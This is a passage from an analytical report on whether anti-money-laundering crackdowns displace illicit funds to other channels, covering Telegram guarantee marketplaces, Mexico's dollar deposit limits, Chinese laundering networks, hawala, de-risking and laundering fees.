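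Tudou closed less than eight months after the ban. The Cryptonomist's *Huione-linked tudou guarantee winds down after $130M USDT refunds, says Bitrace* (2026) reports that it began refunding sellers on 1 January 2026, returning about $3.7 million on the first day and more than $130 million by mid-month. On 6 January, Cambodian and Chinese authorities arrested Chen Zhi, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Scam Marketplace Tudou Guarantee Shutters Telegram Ops*. Chen chaired Prince Group, a Cambodian conglomerate, and is accused of running a huge investment fraud with forced labour. Elliptic saw Tudou's activity drop suddenly over the next few days and suggested that the arrest was the reason. But the refunds had started five days before the arrest, so Tudou's managers either expected trouble or had already decided to close.

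Xinbi then became the largest market. Britain sanctioned it in March 2026, but Robinson's commentary, published afterwards, reported that it was handling $35 million a day and had more than half a million users. The United States sanctioned Xinbi on 9 September. A court authorised the seizure of its Telegram channels, and the authorities took $52.8 million from 52 connected wallets with Tether's help, equal to about a day and a half of Xinbi's turnover. Telegram had officially banned Xinbi by 9 September, according to TRM Labs' *The US Sanctions Xinbi, One of Southeast Asia's Largest Illicit Crypto Marketplaces* (2026). Xinbi's managers told users that they would switch to a stablecoin that is harder to seize.

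### Displacement rates for the two closures

Combined volumes give a rough displacement rate for the closures of Huione and Tudou. Huione received more than $4 billion in the last quarter of 2024, according to Lawfare's *Telegram Is Cooperating With Authorities, for Now*, and Xinbi received more than $1 billion in the same quarter, according to BeInCrypto. Tudou was still tiny. Near the end of 2025, Tudou and Xinbi together handled almost $2 billion a month, a figure from the magazine WIRED that appears in Schneier (2026), in *Telegram Hosting World’s Largest Darknet Market*. Robinson's $35 million a day for Xinbi provides the last figure. In millions of dollars a day, that gives:

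| Period | Huione | Tudou and Xinbi | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last quarter of 2024 | 43 | 12 | 55 |
| End of 2025 | near 0 | 65 | 65 |
| Mid-2026, after Tudou closed | near 0 | 35 | 35 |

Between the first two periods, Huione lost $43 million a day and the other two markets gained $53 million, a displacement rate of about 120%. This rate depends heavily on the starting point. It would be just under 90% if measured from Huione's 2024 peak of $60 million a day, and almost 180% if measured from the $30 million that TRM Labs reported immediately before the ban.

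A displacement rate above 100% probably means the business was growing anyway. If all three markets would have grown by 25% without the ban, the rate falls to about 93%. The same money may also pass through a market several times. According to Batycka's *Crypto darknet markets surge on Telegram after Huione Guarantee shutdown*, Chainalysis was more sceptical about displacement and found that competitors had handled only a fraction of Huione's historical volume. But Elliptic estimates that Tudou processed over $12 billion, nearly all of it after the ban. That averages about $50 million a day, more than Huione received at the end of 2024. Displacement after the Telegram ban was therefore close to complete, at least on Elliptic's numbers.

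The second rate is harder to estimate, because the $65 million figure for the end of 2025 doesn't give Xinbi's share. TRM Labs found that Xinbi's daily receipts nearly doubled between May and December 2025. If they started at $11 million, they reached about $21 million. In that case, Tudou's closure removed $44 million a day and Xinbi gained $14 million, a displacement rate of about 32%.

Elliptic's lifetime totals suggest that Xinbi was already larger. The totals rose from $8.4 billion in May 2025 to $24 billion in September 2026, an average of $32 million a day. If Xinbi handled $35 million a day throughout 2026, it must have averaged about $29 million a day in the months before Tudou closed. On that basis, Tudou's closure removed $36 million a day and Xinbi gained only $6 million, about 17% of the amount removed.

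Both estimates are too low because they leave out the smaller markets. *The Tudou Succession* (d'Eon, 2026), an account from the security company Flare, describes three platforms that each claimed to have bought Tudou's assets. One of them, Tiancheng, did take over Tudou's main channels, kept more than 570,000 of their members, and offered Tudou's former sellers three months without service fees. Flare gives no daily volumes for these platforms. Every $10 million a day they picked up from Tudou would raise the displacement rate by 23 to 28 percentage points, so $20 million a day would bring it to between 70% and 80%.

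Less money seems to have moved to other markets after Tudou closed than after Telegram banned Huione. Police raids may explain much of the difference. Telegram's ban removed a marketplace but left its customers in business, whereas by early 2026 the authorities were also raiding the scam compounds that bought the marketplace's services. The raids may have deterred some fraud, leaving less money to launder, although operators in hiding could also have waited a few months before laundering their money.

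### Ownership ties and Telegram's inaction

Huione's sellers moved to Tudou so quickly partly because Huione had bought 30% of it in December 2024, five months before the ban. TRM Labs found that the sellers used the same wallets at both markets and that Tudou's payment structure closely resembled Huione's. Tudou offered no wallets of its own, so sellers continued to rely on Huione Pay, the group's payment business. Huione Pay's receipts rose by 50% after the ban and then settled about 10% above their earlier level. Much of the first displacement was therefore one business continuing under another name, so counting closed marketplaces would overstate the ban's effect.

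Xinbi grew even though Huione had no known stake in it, so ownership can't explain its growth. Xinbi needed Telegram to let it return. When asked why it had not removed Xinbi's new channels, Telegram said it had decided to stop prohibiting guarantee markets because they gave Chinese users a way around strict limits on moving money abroad. Robinson told The Hacker News that the markets therefore did not need to look for another messaging service.

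Huione also tried to move its users to another app, ChatMe. Few of them went, and volumes there fell steeply, according to TRM Labs. The same managers thus succeeded in moving the same sellers to another market on Telegram but not to a separate app. The comparison is imperfect because sellers who could easily go to Tudou had little reason to try ChatMe, but it suggests that Telegram's inaction mattered more than Huione's stake in Tudou. The stake mainly determined which Telegram market received the sellers.

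Xinbi learned from these closures and started promoting a separate messaging app, SafeW, and its own payment service, XinbiPay, in June 2025, while it was still doing well on Telegram. Few users moved until January 2026, when Tudou's closure made another crackdown seem more likely. In September the United States sanctioned Xinbi and the developers of both SafeW and XinbiPay. The authorities therefore tightened the backup at the same time as the main channel, which is when tightening the backup is most useful under the economic model. Robinson expects Xinbi to try to relaunch but thinks the sanctions will make that very difficult. Estimating a displacement rate for this third step would require volumes for Xinbi and its competitors since September.

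### Garantex, Grinex and the A7A5 stablecoin

Garantex was a cryptocurrency exchange, operated mainly from Moscow, where users converted between cryptocurrency and roubles. The United States sanctioned it in April 2022, four months before sanctioning Tornado Cash, but it stayed open for almost three more years. In March 2025 American, German and Finnish authorities seized its website and servers and froze more than $26 million. American prosecutors said it had processed at least $96 billion since 2019.

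A successor called Grinex soon took over. According to the US Treasury, which sanctioned Grinex in August 2025, Garantex employees had created the new exchange and moved customer deposits to it. Customers whose money the authorities had frozen received A7A5, a stablecoin worth one rouble, as compensation. A company in Kyrgyzstan issues A7A5, which is backed by deposits at a sanctioned Russian state bank. The European Union banned transactions in A7A5 in October 2025.

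As in the move from Huione to Tudou, Garantex's operators steered existing customers to a successor, Grinex. The Russian network also introduced its own stablecoin, A7A5, which made it less dependent on Tether. The total value of A7A5 transfers doesn't show how much of Garantex's business survived, and so can't give a displacement rate, because traders can pass the same tokens back and forth many times. Some transfers may also pay for ordinary imports by Russian companies that sanctions have cut off from foreign banks, which is sanctions evasion but not the laundering of criminal proceeds.

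### Why some closures last

How long a service stays closed is a poor guide to the displacement rate. Huione Guarantee never recovered, and Tornado Cash had not recovered by mid-2025. Most of Huione's trade reappeared at Tudou within weeks, but nobody knows what happened to Tornado Cash's.

American sanctions imposed in the same year had very different effects on Tornado Cash and Garantex, most likely because the two had different kinds of users. Many Tornado Cash users were probably law-abiding, and they reached it through wallets and websites whose owners obeyed the sanctions. Once these users left, criminals had fewer people to hide among. Garantex's customers were largely Russian and had less to fear from American law. Xinbi's customers were mostly breaking the law already, which may be why British sanctions had little visible effect on it. Sanctions seem to work best against channels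 where criminals depend on law-abiding users.

Displacement also depends on what the operators can take with them. A mixer's main asset is its large pool of users, and those who left Tornado Cash one by one have no easy way to return together. A guarantee marketplace depends on its sellers' trust, and its managers can preserve much of that trust by refunding deposits and announcing a new address. Tudou returned over $130 million, which its sellers could then deposit at another market. Moving would have been harder if the authorities had seized that money.

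In the RUSI commentary, Robinson writes that the Chinese laundering networks behind the marketplaces also handle money from North Korean cryptocurrency thefts and Russian sanctions evasion. Closing a shared service can therefore disrupt several groups at once, but a replacement doesn't have to rely on fraud alone for business. Robinson argues that governments should put pressure on Telegram and Tether, which nearly all the marketplaces use, instead of closing markets one at a time. His firm sells the tracing services that this policy would require, so he has an interest in it. Still, the failure of ChatMe supports his view that Telegram is harder to replace than any single market on it.

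## Case reports on cash, hawala and trade

Cash, hawala and false invoices leave no public ledger, so researchers can't add up daily receipts before and after a crackdown as they can for Telegram marketplaces. Most knowledge of these channels comes from police files, banks' suspicious transaction reports and the accounts that government agencies compile from both. These sources describe how launderers work in far more detail than the economic studies do, but they rarely show how much money moved.

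### The argument that money moves like water

The saying that laundered money moves like water comes from the economists Unger and den Hertog. They argued in the early 2010s that AML rules had so far mainly led criminals to switch from one channel to another. They reasoned that since criminals were earning roughly as much as before and banks had become harder to use, the money must have gone into less regulated parts of finance, trade, property and electronic payments.

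Unger and den Hertog relied mainly on drug figures to gauge criminals' earnings. Cocaine production had not fallen since 1995, and whenever supply shrank the price rose, which kept sellers' revenue steady. Opium production had dropped from 9,000 tonnes in 2007 to 7,800, still above its long-run average of 5,000. They also assumed that criminals had not begun to spend more of their money with one another, a change that would have reduced the need to launder it.

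The argument infers displacement from what is left over, so it depends on how accurate the other figures are. The United Nations' estimate of the world drug market in 2010, between $200 billion and $400 billion, was too wide for even a $50 billion fall in laundering to be detectable. Unger and den Hertog write that even the direction of the trend is hard to establish. They also had no measure of how much illicit money had left the banks. If banks were still handling most of it, drug revenue would have stayed just as steady without displacement.

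They also did not observe money arriving anywhere else. The largest figure they cite comes from the finance professor John Zdanowicz, who looked for American shipments with unusually high or low prices. He estimated that mispriced trade moved $167 billion out of the United States in 2004 and $189 billion in 2006. But his method treats the most extreme 10% of prices as suspicious whatever their cause, so the total tends to rise whenever trade grows.

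Unger and den Hertog acknowledge that proving substitution would require long data series for each sector, and these did not exist. They also expected criminals to have to spend more money and effort on the new routes, a qualification that the comparison with water leaves out.

### Mexico's limits on dollar cash

Mexico is a better test because its authorities measured the fall in the channel they targeted. Before 2010, traffickers smuggled dollar notes from the United States into Mexico and deposited them in Mexican banks. The money then returned to American banks by wire transfer, and the Mexican banks shipped their surplus notes back to the United States. FinCEN's *Guidance to Financial Institutions on the Repatriation of Currency Smuggled into Mexico* (2006) described the smuggling as an increasingly common threat.

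In June 2010 Mexico's finance ministry limited the dollar cash that banks could accept. Individuals can generally deposit up to $4,000 a month, and businesses in border and tourist areas up to $14,000. The limits on individuals took effect within days. Those on companies took effect in September, when the ministry also placed similar restrictions on exchange houses and brokerages.

Mexican banks exported an average of $2.7 billion in dollar notes per quarter in 2009 and $990 million per quarter in 2012, according to FinCEN's *Supplement on U.S. Currency Restrictions on Banks in Mexico* (2013). That is a fall of 63%, or about $6.8 billion a year. Much of the missing cash may have been lawful, because the limits also applied to dollars that tourists and border shops brought to the banks. The $6.8 billion is therefore a rough upper bound on the illicit cash that the limits kept out of the banks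 each year.

American banks soon noticed changes on their side of the border. FinCEN's *Update on U.S. Currency Restrictions in Mexico* (2012) describes increasing use of accounts where cash was deposited in one part of the United States and the money was paid out in another, often in southern California. More cash was also entering the country from Mexico at certain border crossings. Some traffickers had apparently stopped smuggling cash south, while others still smuggled it into Mexico and then sent it back by a different route.

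Two years later the reported route had changed again. FinCEN's *Update on U.S. Currency Restrictions in Mexico* (2014) describes criminals using the same kind of account to pay for goods, which Mexican businesses then sold for pesos. In this form of trade-based laundering, a broker uses a trafficker's dollars to pay an American exporter on behalf of a Mexican importer. The importer's pesos go to the trafficker, so neither the dollars nor the pesos have to cross the border.

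In September 2014 about 1,000 officers raided Los Angeles Fashion District businesses suspected of such schemes and seized more than $90 million in cash, according to FinCEN's then director (Shasky Calvery 2014). The raids show that the route existed and could handle large sums. But even if Mexico's limits had diverted all of the seized cash to this route, it would account for only about 1.3% of one year's fall in note exports.

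### Did the limits cause the shift?

The order of events fits displacement. In 2014 FinCEN was rightly cautious, writing only that the limits "may have led" criminals to use these schemes, even though it had access to bank reports and police information that outside researchers lack.

When the limits began, FinCEN (2010) warned American banks that they might see changes as a result and asked them to write "MX Restriction" in any suspicious transaction report that seemed connected. Bank staff will look harder at cash deposits linked to Mexico after such a warning, so reports would probably have risen even if traffickers had changed nothing. The advisories of 2012 to 2014 don't give the number of tagged reports or compare it with the number of similar reports before June 2010.

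The increase in cash entering from Mexico is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on a bank employee's suspicion, but the border records were incomplete. Shasky Calvery said that carriers had routinely misused an exemption from declaring the cash they moved.

Trade-based laundering was also well known before Mexico imposed the limits. FinCEN had published an advisory about it four months earlier, in February 2010. Traffickers may have expanded a route they were already using, which would still be displacement, or investigators may have become better at finding it. In other countries, Fracassi and colleagues found that trade in the goods launderers favour fell when AML policies became stricter, which is evidence against displacement into trade.

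Mexico revised its limits in 2014, and Shasky Calvery said FinCEN would closely watch the effect on the American accounts. If the original limits had pushed money into those accounts, loosening them should have drawn some of it back. Comparing the accounts before and after the revision would have tested the causal claim much better than more examples of the route.

Some traffickers evidently still found it worthwhile to move banknotes across the border fifteen years after the limits. In 2025 FinCEN issued another alert about cartels smuggling bulk cash. According to Mondaq, the alert highlighted the role of Mexican and American armoured car companies in bringing the proceeds into US banks.

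The Mexican limits probably caused some displacement. Note exports fell by a large amount, and several of the reported changes are what one would expect from traffickers shut out of Mexican banks. But nobody has measured the rise in the other channels, so the displacement rate could be anywhere from modest to complete.

### How Chinese underground banking grew

Traffickers with dollars in the United States still needed pesos in Mexico, and Chinese laundering networks offered a quick way to get them. A trafficker hands over dollars in an American city, and the network's associate in Mexico pays out pesos almost at once. The network sells the dollars to Chinese citizens who want money in the United States, and these buyers pay in renminbi inside China. Importers in Mexico who need renminbi to buy Chinese goods then give the network more pesos in exchange. Like hawala, the system works without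 sending money across a border.

China lets its citizens convert only about $50,000 a year into foreign currency, and it began enforcing strict capital controls in 2016 after a surge of money leaving the country. FinCEN (2025) attributes the rise of Chinese money laundering networks partly to these controls and partly to Mexico's limits on dollar deposits. Traffickers were left with dollars they couldn't easily bank, and Chinese savers had a reason to buy dollars unofficially.

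The economic model assumes that the cost of the second channel stays the same while regulators tighten the first. In this case, however, China's capital controls made the second channel cheaper. The networks earn most of their money from the Chinese buyers, so they can charge the cartels little. A policy meant to keep savings in China therefore made it easier to launder drug money in Los Angeles.

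The timing suggests that China's controls mattered more than Mexico's. The Chinese crackdown came six years after the Mexican limits, and the first shifts that FinCEN reported after 2010 involved American bank accounts and trade rather than Chinese brokers. Other causes are also plausible. FinCEN's *Chinese Money Laundering Networks*, a study of bank reports, attributes the networks' success to their reliability, low fees, worldwide presence and access to American banks, and says they took advantage of China's growing role in world trade. Such networks might have become the cartels' preferred launderers even if Mexican banks had kept accepting dollars.

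### What the $312 billion counts

The same study contains the largest number in this part of the debate. Between 2020 and 2024, financial institutions filed 137,153 reports of suspicious activity that FinCEN linked to possible Chinese laundering networks, with a combined value of about $312 billion. The study breaks some of this down by what the reports mention:

| Subject of the reports | Number of reports | Reported value |
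|---|---|---|
| All reports | 137,153 | $312 billion |
| Cash deposits | 46,360 | over $33 billion |
| People described as Chinese students | 20,282 | $13.8 billion |
| Property | 17,389 | over $53.7 billion |
| Credit cards | 16,799 | $19 billion |
| Trade-based laundering, by name | 512 | $9.7 billion |

The rows overlap, because one report can mention both cash and property.

The total is not an estimate of how much money the networks laundered. FinCEN warns that the reports can include lawful activity, attempted transactions, money both entering and leaving an account, and transfers between accounts. The same money may therefore be counted more than once, especially if a bank files several reports on one customer. The average report covers about $2.3 million but the median only $86,000, so a few very large reports make up much of the total.

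FinCEN found the reports by searching for people with Chinese passports and for words that suggest underground banking, then removed false positives. Such a search will also find students who have no link to cartels but whose parents broke Chinese currency rules to pay for their education. Because the search covers only people with Chinese passports, it can't show whether Chinese networks took business from Colombian or Mexican brokers, which would require the same figures for those brokers.

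In August 2025 FinCEN asked banks to use a special term when they suspected Chinese networks of laundering for Mexican cartels. FinCEN said it had received more than 500 such reports over the following months, covering about $7.1 billion in transactions between December 2018 and November 2025. That is around 2% of the earlier $312 billion figure. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because banks had only a few months to file the later reports and may not have used the term in every relevant case. But the later reports cover only suspected laundering for Mexican cartels, so the gap is still a reason not to treat the $312 billion as cartel money.

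Neither figure can show displacement from Mexican banks. The study's earliest reports date from 2020, ten years after the limits, and its published total combines five years. Researchers would need annual figures starting before 2010 to see whether the networks grew as the Mexican channel shrank.

The low count for trade may reflect what banks can detect more than how often launderers use trade. Bank staff can see large cash deposits but rarely see what is in a shipping container. FinCEN found signs of trade-based laundering in other reports that did not use the term. One institution identified a suspected scheme in which buyers used credit cards to purchase more than $6 billion of electronics and gift cards between 2019 and 2024. If its reports are among the 512, that scheme accounts for over 60% of their total value.

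### Cartel money and cryptocurrency

Court cases suggest that some of this business now involves cryptocurrency. In May 2021 a man was driving through Pasadena, California, with about $600,000 in drug money to hand over at a stash house. An intermediary for the Sinaloa Cartel had hired a Chinese broker known as "Dr. P" to turn the cash into cryptocurrency, according to *How Industrial-Scale Crypto Laundering Sustains Mexico's Synthetic Drug Trade* (Kay, 2025).

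More recent cases follow a similar pattern. Periódico Zócalo's *Condenan en EU a 12 años de prisión y multa millonaria* (2026) reports that a US court sentenced a Chinese man living in Honduras to 12 years in prison for laundering millions through cryptocurrency for the Jalisco cartel, after undercover agents caught him. Cheang's *Cambodia-US operation uncovers money laundering link to Sinaloa Cartel* (2026) reports that Cambodian police working with the US Drug Enforcement Administration raided four sites in and around Phnom Penh in August 2026. They confiscated drugs, laboratories, more than a tonne of chemicals and about $7 million in cryptocurrency that officials linked to the Sinaloa Cartel.

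American prosecutors say that brokers for Mexican cartels responded to tougher enforcement by sending more drug profits through cryptocurrency (Fortune, 2026). The cases of four defendants whom Mexico had recently sent to the United States partly showed how these brokers work. The prosecutors may be right, but cryptocurrency also became faster, cheaper and more widely available during the same years, so brokers had reasons to adopt it even without police pressure.

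In the Pasadena case, cryptocurrency also replaced only part of the older channel. The traffickers still sold drugs for banknotes and needed someone in California to take the cash. FinCEN likewise describes cryptocurrency as another way for the Chinese networks to pay the cartels in Mexico. For street drug sales, cryptocurrency and cash brokers are therefore complements, so arresting the brokers also makes cryptocurrency harder to use.

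Seizure figures exaggerate the shift from cash to cryptocurrency. According to the Institute for Financial Integrity's *Inside the Cartels and Chinese Money Laundering Networks Driving Criminal Economics* (2026), the DEA now seizes more cryptocurrency than cash. But cryptocurrency is easier to trace and freeze than banknotes, which agents have to find physically. Agents could seize more cryptocurrency than cash even if traffickers moved ten times as much in cash. That would fit the U.S. Treasury's judgement that most laundering still uses conventional means.

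### Hawala after crackdowns

Money that banks have turned away may move through hawala. Governments began to scrutinize hawala more closely after the attacks of September 2001, and FATF issued special recommendations on terrorist financing that October. Hawala is still widespread. Moonstone's *Underground banking becomes ‘money laundering as a service’* (2026) reports that nearly 90% of the jurisdictions that answered a FATF survey had hawala or other underground banking. More than 80% named it among the main channels or techniques of professional launderers.

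These percentages are shares of governments, so they don't measure how much money moves through hawala. A country with a single large case could give the same answer as one where hawala handles most criminal proceeds. The figures also don't show that stricter bank rules caused hawala to grow, since in many countries hawala is older than the banks.

FATF's September 2026 survey, which drew on evidence from more than 50 jurisdictions, is more useful as an account of how hawala has changed. Nearly 70% of respondents said brokers were adopting new technology. FATF describes customers starting transfers from mobile wallets and banking apps, and brokers settling with one another in stablecoins. Professional launderers also use bank accounts and prepaid cards to move money into and out of these networks.

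So the brokers have become more dependent on regulated companies even as they compete with them. A broker who settles by bank transfer loses business if the bank closes his account, whereas one who settles in cash or goods may be barely affected. Stricter bank rules could therefore push customers towards hawala while making it harder for brokers to serve them. Whether hawala grows or shrinks depends on how easily the brokers can settle without banks.

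### Al Barakaat and the Somali remittance firms

The best-known crackdown on an informal transfer business mostly affected people who had done nothing wrong. In November 2001 the United States froze the assets of Al Barakaat, a company that many Somalis abroad used to send money home, and alleged that it funded al-Qaeda. 9/11 Commission staff later reported that the FBI agents who examined the company's records had found no direct evidence linking it to terrorism.

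Somali families still needed the money, and rival companies such as Dahabshiil took over much of the business. The displaced money was mainly migrants' lawful wages. An official who counted only the frozen accounts would have recorded a success against terrorist financing, and one who counted only the money flowing to Dahabshiil might have concluded that terrorists had switched companies, because neither count separates the few possible criminals from the many migrants.

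The surviving companies then had trouble keeping their bank accounts. In 2013 Barclays told Dahabshiil and many other money transfer firms that it would stop serving them. Dahabshiil won a temporary court order and settled with the bank the next year. In February 2015 Merchants Bank of California, which handled a large part of the money that Somalis in the United States sent home, closed its accounts for Somali firms. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2018 that some American transfer firms without bank accounts had turned to cash couriers, including for money going to Somalia.

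The couriers are clear evidence that closing bank accounts can move money into a less visible channel. However, the firms that used them were licensed and willing to talk to government auditors. A criminal broker with customers to serve might well do the same as these firms, but their behaviour doesn't show how much criminal money moved.

### De-risking and the people it harms

A bank can close such an account without believing that the customer is a criminal. Suppose it earns $5,000 a year from a small transfer company and spends $20,000 checking the company's transactions. Closing the account saves $15,000 a year and removes the risk of a fine. Lowery and Ramachandran argue in *Unintended Consequences of Anti–Money Laundering Policies for Poor Countries* that AML rules have created categories of customers whose business cannot cover the cost of compliance.

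Tightening a channel is likely to harm migrants' families, small businesses that need loans or trade finance, and people who receive aid during wars and disasters. The harm can be severe in places with few alternatives. An aid group that can't transfer money to a conflict zone can't pay its local staff, and a family that relies on a relative's wages from abroad may have to wait for the money or pay more to receive it.

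The evidence that de-risking happens is much better than the evidence on how much harm it does. Shasky Calvery told the Mexican bankers that money transfer businesses in the United States and elsewhere were losing their accounts, and that some banks had said the costs of serving them outweighed the benefits. She added that the rules were not meant to exclude legitimate businesses. Reports like these establish a pattern but don't show how many families lost money or how much. The Colombian study by Slutzky and colleagues is one of the few to measure a comparable side effect, the sales that small firms lost when their banks cut lending.

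Some people choose hawala for ordinary reasons, even when a bank would serve them. *Hawala in the 21st century* (2026), an editorial in Pakistan's Express Tribune, says that brokers often charge no fee, offer good exchange rates and deliver faster than licensed companies. *Hawala & Alternative Remittance Systems*, a US government page, notes that the features that attract migrants, such as efficiency and the lack of a paper trail, also attract criminals.

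De-risking can make this overlap worse. Closing the accounts of migrants and transfer firms sends lawful customers to the informal brokers whom criminals also use, whereas the sanctions on Tornado Cash probably left criminals with fewer lawful users to hide among. Informal brokers then have more ordinary business to mix with illicit transfers, and the authorities receive fewer reports about either. Lowery and Ramachandran similarly warn that AML policies may defeat themselves by making money flows less transparent. FATF now recommends that countries combine enforcement against informal brokers with efforts to bring more people into the regulated system.

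### What police files and interviews can prove

A single well-investigated case can prove that a channel exists, which no statistical study of county business counts has done. Seized messages and account books can show who hired a broker and what the broker did with the money. They could prove displacement directly if a trafficker wrote that he had switched to a Chinese broker because a Mexican bank had refused his dollars. Such evidence about the same client before and after a new rule would be far more convincing than separate cases from different years.

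Case counts are a poor guide to how much money moves through each channel, because the police detect some channels more easily than others. If launderers run 100 schemes with bank accounts and 100 with false invoices, the police might discover 20 of the first kind and two of the second. If customs officers then receive better training and discover six invoice schemes the next year, recorded invoice cases will triple even though the launderers have changed nothing. Such training often follows a new rule or a warning about displacement, so cases tend to rise just when displacement would also raise them.

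Typology reports, in which agencies describe common laundering methods, also depend on what governments choose to submit. FATF's *Professional Money Laundering Executive Summary* says that its researchers looked for links between professional launderers and terrorist financing but received too little material for a separate section. Readers might wrongly take the lack of a section to mean that there were few links. Practitioners at the 2026 summit of the Global Coalition to Fight Financial Crime also thought that official risk assessments give too little attention to trade-based laundering.

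Many of these publications also repeat one another, so five that agree may all rest on one agency's investigations. FinCEN's 2025 account of how cartels and Chinese networks came to work together cites Senate testimony by a DEA official. The Congressional Research Service's *Chinese Money Laundering Networks* also relies on the DEA, and states only that the cartels "reportedly" benefit from the networks.

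Unlike transaction data, interviews can show why launderers chose a channel. But convicted launderers are people whose methods failed, and defendants hoping for a shorter sentence have a reason to tell investigators what they already believe. Bankers and police officers mainly know about the methods they have been looking for.

Case evidence is also biased towards showing displacement over deterrence. A trafficker who loses one channel and finds another may end up in a police file that describes both, whereas someone who gives up a fraud because he can't get the money out leaves no file. Investigators could therefore collect hundreds of true accounts of criminals switching channels even if most of those affected by a rule had stopped offending.

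## Fees and payment blockades as evidence of which channels are hard to replace

Case files rarely show how much money changed channels, but they sometimes record what a launderer charged. The rise in that fee after a channel closes measures how much worse the next-best channel is. Suppose a trafficker pays 5% to launder money through banks, and a second channel with plenty of room costs 7%. If regulators shut him out of the banks, he can move everything to the second channel and will never pay more than 7%. If his fee jumps to 20% instead, either he had no cheap substitute or the substitute filled up quickly.

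A fee that does not change after a control is imposed is harder to interpret, because the substitute may be almost as good as the original channel, or the control may never have kept anyone out of the original. Researchers also need to know how much money left the targeted channel to tell which explanation is right. Mexico's limits on dollar deposits clearly kept notes out of its banks, so a record of the fees traffickers paid before and after June 2010 would have shown how much the limits hurt them.

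### What launderers have charged

In *Money Laundering*, a review of the research, Levi and Reuter (2006) point out that the price of laundering can mean either what the launderer receives or the share of the money that never returns to its owner. A shopkeeper might charge a dealer 5% to mix drug cash with his takings, but the false sales could also create a 5% sales tax bill, bringing the dealer's total loss to 10%. The total loss matters more when the aim is to deny criminals money, and the launderer's commission can badly understate it.

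The most detailed cost data come from the Netherlands, where police found the financial records of people who smuggled cocaine money to Colombia as banknotes. *Cash and carry* (Soudijn and Reuter, 2016) puts the total cost at more than 10% of the money, perhaps as much as 17%. For the United States, *Name Your Price* (Nazzari and Favarin, 2026) collects the commissions of professional launderers from 88 large criminal cases. The table lists these figures with older ones from Levi and Reuter's review, which drew on work by Reuter and Truman.

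| Period | Service | Fee or cost | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1980s | Laundering for a drug trafficker | 4.5%, or 5% for fast service | An American undercover operation |
| Around 2002 | Laundering commissions | 4–8%, sometimes 12% | A study that the US Treasury cited |
| Mid-2000s | Laundering for drug dealers | 7–15% | Investigators' experience |
| 2003–2008 | Smuggling cash from the Netherlands to Colombia | Over 10%, perhaps 17% | The smugglers' own accounts |
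| 2007–2024 | Professional laundering in large US cases | Median of 8% | 88 criminal cases |

US commissions look much the same in the newest data as they did around 2002, despite two decades of additional AML rules. This is weak evidence that criminals always had a cheap substitute, because the figures come from different kinds of cases. The 8% is also a single median for 18 years, which would hide a rise or fall within that period. The undercover operation produced reports of much higher margins later on, so reported prices varied even within one investigation.

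Fees differ more between crimes than between decades. Nazzari and Favarin found a median fee of 7% for both drug trafficking and fraud, but 26% for cybercrime. Money stolen from bank accounts is probably expensive to launder because victims report it quickly and banks try to recall it, whereas nobody reports drug proceeds as missing.

Some white-collar criminals once paid far less. Levi and Reuter describe a banker in the Cayman Islands who charged fraudsters and tax evaders $5,000 to open an account and $3,000 a year to manage it, and kept 1% of what their money earned overnight at other banks. On $1 million, the fixed charges come to 0.8% in the first year. Most of his customers already held their money electronically, so they did not need to get cash into a bank. Levi and Reuter also thought that by 2006 a trafficker would have struggled to find a Caribbean banker willing to accept suitcases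 of cash. AML rules had evidently closed some cheap services, but there is no later price from a similar banker to show how much more his customers had to pay.

### The cost of moving banknotes

The Dutch records show why cash is expensive to move. Soudijn and Reuter studied six businesses that only carried cocaine money to Colombia, each handling tens of millions of euros a year. Exchanging small notes for large ones cost 3%, and each courier then carried between €200,000 and €400,000. At €300,000 a trip, moving €100 million takes more than 330 trips. The smugglers recruited hundreds of people who had no other role in the drug trade.

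Couriers can also lose everything they carry. Customs officers found more than €700,000 at a single crossing between Serbia and North Macedonia, according to the Global Initiative, which studies organised crime. Two or three of the Dutch couriers would carry that much between them.

Traffickers paid 10% to 17% although other services charged 4% to 8%, which suggests that the cheaper channels were closed to them, too small or too risky. The comparison is imperfect because some of the American commissions may cover only one stage of laundering, while the Dutch smugglers delivered the money to another continent. The records also begin in 2003, long after banks had started checking cash deposits, so they don't cover what traffickers paid before the checks.

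An expensive channel also gives competitors a reason to offer something cheaper. Policing Insight, a policing magazine, argues that the burden of smuggling cash allowed cryptocurrency to gain a role in the drug trade. Peso brokers, who match traffickers' dollars with importers' pesos, may have been another cheap alternative. One broker claimed to charge less for larger sums. Levi and Reuter expected brokers to charge more for them, because the risk of detection should rise with the amount. If the broker's claim was true and typical, peso brokers had spare capacity and could have taken on new customers without raising their fees.

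### Why fees can fall while controls tighten

A falling fee can be misleading, because the fee traffickers pay can fall even when enforcement has raised launderers' costs. This can happen with Chinese laundering networks, which earn most of their money from savers who want dollars. Suppose a broker's costs are 6% of the money he handles, and he charges traffickers 6%. Tougher enforcement raises his costs to 8%, but Chinese savers begin to pay him 5% for the dollars. He can now charge traffickers only 3% and still cover his costs.

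Knowing how much money is laundered would help to explain a change in brokers' fees. If new brokers enter the market, fees should fall and volume should rise. If criminals earn less and so have less to launder, both should fall. If enforcement drives brokers out, fees should rise and volume should fall. But several of these changes can happen at once, and the volume is usually unknown.

Fees can also be high for reasons largely unrelated to AML rules. Ferwerda (2026) argues in *The money laundering market* that criminals have trouble finding and trusting launderers, so a launderer often has a local monopoly. Demand is also fairly insensitive to price, because criminals eventually need to spend their money. A monopolist can charge almost as much as the customer's next-best option costs. The fee may therefore rise when regulators tighten an alternative that nobody is using, and stay the same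 when the launderer's own costs rise. If demand is as insensitive as Ferwerda suggests, higher fees will mostly transfer money from customers to launderers, with little effect on the amount laundered.

Interpreting a laundering fee also requires knowing the quality of the service it buys. Levi (2020), in *Evaluating the Control of Money Laundering and Its Underlying Offences*, notes that criminals pay to use their money in lawful markets and to worry less about confiscation. If an 8% fee once covered buying a house with a convincing paper trail and now covers only a transfer abroad, laundering has become more expensive even though the fee hasn't changed.

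Levi and Reuter concluded in 2006 that the effects of AML controls on laundering prices were known only from anecdotes. Police did not record fees systematically because they did not need them for a conviction, although the US government had acknowledged in 2002 that it should collect them. Nazzari and Favarin have since estimated much better how much laundering costs, but not how a particular rule changes the cost. Estimating that change would require fees for similar jobs before and after the rule, ideally with a comparison group.

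Researchers have better price data for lawful payments. In the US Federal Reserve paper *Clean Money, High Costs?*, Stebunovs (2025) finds that laundering risk adds more to the cost of cross-border payments in rich countries with strong enforcement than in developing countries with weak enforcement. He explains that strong enforcement makes firms charge risky customers for their own risk instead of spreading the cost over all customers. Anti-money-laundering rules therefore affect prices, at least for lawful customers, and those who face the highest charges have more reason to use an informal broker.

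### The banks behind spam

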